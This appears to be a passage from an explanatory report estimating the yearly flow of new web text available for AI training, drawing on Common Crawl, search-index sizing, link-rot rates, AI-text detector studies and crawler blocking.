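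These 14 trillion tokens are near the bottom of the 2022 range, and they are raw text, including menus, duplicates and spam. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found that only 58% of the pages in crawls since 2019 had at least 500 characters of main text after software removed menus and other boilerplate. If 10% to 40% of web text is worth training on, as the 2024 Epoch paper estimated, between 1.4 and 5.5 trillion of the tokens would remain.

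The figure also depends on how Common Crawl runs its crawls. Common Crawl attributes changes in their size to the supply of seeds (the addresses from which the crawler starts), the schedule for revisiting pages, and operating problems. The number of new addresses fell by 39% between December 2025 and June 2026, but this does not mean that people posted 39% less. In March 2025, Common Crawl raised the size at which it cuts off long pages from 1 to 5 mebibytes, which increased the amount of text in the archive but not on the web.

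Common Crawl also has a long backlog of existing pages to crawl. In 2024 it had about 75 billion unique addresses, while Google's index had perhaps 250 billion pages. At 7.8 billion new addresses a year, Common Crawl would need about 22 years to close that gap, even if people stopped posting. With a bigger budget, it would find more new pages each month regardless of how much people were writing.

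A new address may also lead to old text. The crawler may have found a page from 2009 for the first time, or a site may have moved to a new domain. Common Crawl also tries to count distinct content by computing a fingerprint of each page, but a copy with a different date or advertisement can have a different fingerprint. The 14 trillion tokens also leave out some new text. About 70% of the pages in each crawl are at addresses already in the archive, and the figure excludes any text added to those pages since the last visit, such as new replies in a forum thread.

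### Sizing Google's index

Search engines cover more of the web than Common Crawl, and researchers can estimate the size of their indexes from how often words occur. For example, if a word appears on one in every 1,000 pages in a large sample of the web and Google reports 250 million results for it, Google's index should contain about 250 billion pages.

For the 2024 version of their paper, Villalobos and colleagues repeated this with 100 words, using a method van den Bosch, Bogers and de Kunder published in 2016. The words ranged from very common to rare, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale of frequency. They measured the frequencies in RefinedWeb, a cleaned collection of web pages. The median estimate was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 to 1,200 billion. At 7,000 bytes a page, 250 billion pages hold about 440 trillion tokens, close to the paper's estimate of 510 trillion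 for the indexed web.

The researchers checked whether changes in vocabulary could distort the method. Using word frequencies from different years between 2013 and 2021 changed the result by less than 10%. Google's result counts are a much larger source of uncertainty. The researchers got their counts through Google's API, which reports about twice as many results as the ordinary search page for the same words.

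The 2022 version of the paper by Villalobos and colleagues put the search index at tens of billions of pages, based on counts from the search page. The later version puts it at 250 billion, but the researchers attribute most of their difference from earlier results to the source of the counts, so the increase between versions is not a reliable measure of growth.

Measured consistently, the index has not grown steadily at all. Van den Bosch and colleagues followed it for nine years and found large swings around a stable average. Villalobos and colleagues find this surprising, since the number of internet users and the number of Wikipedia pages both kept rising, and they propose three explanations:

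- **Link rot.** Pages may disappear about as fast as people add new ones.
- **A limit set by Google.** The company may keep its index within a fixed range to control costs, dropping the least useful pages as better ones appear.
- **Western bias.** Google and Common Crawl may both miss much of the web outside the West, where most new users live.

Link rot alone is a weak explanation for the index staying level. If a fixed share of all pages disappears every year, the total eventually grows at the same rate as the number of pages added each year. The share of people online more than doubled during those nine years, so the number of pages added each year should have risen considerably. To keep the index level, an ever larger share of pages would have had to disappear each year.

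A limit set by Google would better explain the flat average, and Google has said that it doesn't index every page it crawls. If Google does limit the index, its size depends on Google's decisions, much as the size of a crawl depends on Common Crawl's, and a flat index isn't evidence that the web has stopped growing.

The evidence on whether web crawls favor Western pages is mixed. About 45% of the pages in Common Crawl are in English, but one survey that Villalobos and colleagues cite put English at only 20% of web content. They calculate that correcting for this would multiply the estimated size of the web by at most 2.25. In the pages that Visokay and colleagues studied, the share with only English text fell only slightly, from 39% in 2019 to 36% in 2026, even though many people outside the West came online in that period. Either those people post mostly on platforms that crawlers can't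 reach, or the crawler isn't finding their pages.

### Net growth of 0% to 10%

The 2024 paper's range of 0% to 10% for net growth is a judgment based on several proxies. The flat index supports the lower end. The upper end is well above the growth in internet users (1.8% a year in the paper's source) and in Wikipedia pages, and well below the 24% rise in internet traffic. The researchers weigh this growth against link rot. The studies they cite mostly find that 2% to 16% of links stop working in a year.

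Growth of 0 to 10% a year on a stock of 510 trillion tokens is a net gain of 0 to 51 trillion tokens a year. At 10%, the stock would reach about 900 trillion tokens by 2030.

Adding back the text that disappears gives the flow. If text disappears at the same rate as links break, the flow in trillions of tokens a year is:

| | 2% disappears | 16% disappears |
|---|---|---|
| **No net growth** | 10 | 82 |
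| **10% net growth** | 61 | 133 |

The rate of link rot therefore affects the flow more than the rate of net growth, and it is no better known. Half of all links would stop working in 34 years at a rate of 2% a year, but in four years at 16%. Several of the studies followed links in academic journals and another followed links in the New York Times, and pages cited in such publications may last longer than average. On the other hand, some broken links lead to documents that have only moved, so text disappears more slowly than links.

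The number of internet users offers another way to narrow the range. In the internet-users model, the flow of new text grows as fast as the number of users, and over the long run the stock should too. At the current 3% a year, the stock would gain about 15 trillion tokens annually. If only 2% of text disappears each year, the stock's growth could take decades to slow to that rate.

### How many new pages AI writes

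None of these methods separates human text from AI-written text. Researchers try to do this with detectors, programs that look for statistical patterns typical of language model output.

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled pages from the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of saved web pages. They took the earliest saved copy of each page, kept only those in English, and selected the longest paragraph. If it had at least 100 words, they ran it through Pangram v3, a commercial AI-text detector. By mid-2025, the detector classified about 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from zero before ChatGPT's release.

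The detector made no mistakes on texts of more than 50 words in the researchers' own tests, but they used only 20 human and 20 AI texts of each length. A detector that wrongly flags 10% of human texts would still have a 12% chance of making no mistakes on 20 of them. The detector flagged almost no pages from before ChatGPT, which is better evidence that false alarms are rare. The sample has the same problem with dates as Common Crawl, since a page that the Internet Archive first saved in 2025 may be much older. Older pages in the sample would mean that the AI share of truly new pages is higher than 35%.

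*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of all pages and over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release showed significant signs of AI authorship.

The second figure is less certain because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and Pew Research Center warns in its methodology that these pages are not a random subset of the web. Pew used Open Pangram, a free detector from the same company, which flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. It agreed with the company's commercial detector on 96% of pages, but when most pages are human-written, two detectors will agree on most of them by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61.

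Visokay and colleagues got a much higher figure for the web as a whole. They analyzed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl in all languages and estimated that 24% contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 33% for pages only in English and 17% for pages with no English. It was nearly 30% on .com sites and about 6% on American government and university sites.

They also used Open Pangram, along with a second detector for pages in English, but corrected for the detectors' errors. Since almost no text online was AI-written before 2022, they treated flags on earlier pages as false alarms, which occurred at a rate of 4.5% for pages only in English and 28.5% for pages that mixed English with another language. They used texts of known origin to measure how much AI text the detectors missed. Open Pangram caught about 73% of the fully AI-generated English texts but only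 36% of the AI texts in other languages, so the estimate for non-English pages depends on a large correction.

These corrections explain part of the gap between 10% and 33% for English pages. Subtracting Pew's 1% of false alarms from the 10% leaves 9%. If only 58% of pages have enough text to judge, this becomes about 16% of those pages, and allowing for missed AI text raises it to about 21%. The rest of the gap may come from differences in how the two teams extracted text and set the detector's threshold. For newly published pages, Pew and Dolezal et al. both estimate roughly a third, but neither corrected for AI text that the detector missed, and both used detectors from the same company.

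Pew's figures give a rough idea of how quickly people add pages. If detectors flag 35% of pages from after ChatGPT's release, 1% of older pages and 10% of all pages, then about 26% of the snapshot dates from after the release, or 7% for each year since. The internet-users model gives a similar yearly flow of 8.7% of the stock. The estimate from Pew's figures assumes that pages with dates are typical. If the AI share of all recent pages were 20%, the yearly figure would be 13%.

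### Pages, tokens and human writing

If a third of new pages are AI-written, AI's share of new text could be higher or lower, depending on page length. Suppose that 35 of every 100 new pages are AI-written. If those pages average 500 words and the human ones 1,500, AI accounts for 15% of the words. With the lengths reversed, it accounts for 62%. The studies also include pages that a person wrote and an AI edited in the AI share, and Dolezal and colleagues judged each page by a single paragraph. Short posts and comments don't contain enough text for the detectors, so the results don't apply to social networks.

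A rising AI share also doesn't show that people are writing less. If people publish 100 pages a year and AI systems add another 54, AI's share goes from zero to 35% while human output stays the same. Common Crawl collects about two billion pages a month however many exist, so as AI-written pages multiply, they displace human-written pages from the sample, which can make human output seem to fall when it hasn't.

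For a developer who relies on Common Crawl, though, the human text in the archive does shrink. If AI wrote 35% of the 14 trillion new tokens, about 9 trillion human tokens a year would be left. The AI share is probably still rising. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI's share of all pages has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the previous two years. They also cite the firm Graphite, which found that AI's share of new English articles was roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. The two findings are compatible, because AI's share of all pages keeps rising as long as its share is higher among new pages than old ones.

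### Sites that block crawlers

Website owners can ask particular crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt, though some block crawlers unintentionally. According to Common Crawl, many search optimization specialists don't realize that restricting its crawler may keep their sites out of AI search. Common Crawl also publishes a list of the legal opt-out requests it has received.

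In the audit by Longpre and colleagues, the share of tokens closed to crawlers rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. If the same shares apply to new text, the usable flow from the audited sources fell by 18% to 31%, even if people wrote as much as before. The number of internet users is growing by 3% a year, and at that rate it would take between 6 and 13 years to make up the loss. The loss across the whole web should be smaller, because an average site is probably less likely to block crawlers than the prominent ones in the audit.

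Sites that block Common Crawl are already missing from its archive, so subtracting this loss from the 14 trillion tokens would count it twice. These sites are also missing from the measurements of AI-written text that use the archive. If they are mostly newspapers and other publishers that pay human writers, those measurements overstate AI's share of the web.

Blocking crawlers reduces developers' access to new text more than to old text. When a newspaper blocks crawlers, developers who copied its old articles still have them, but they can no longer collect new ones without permission.
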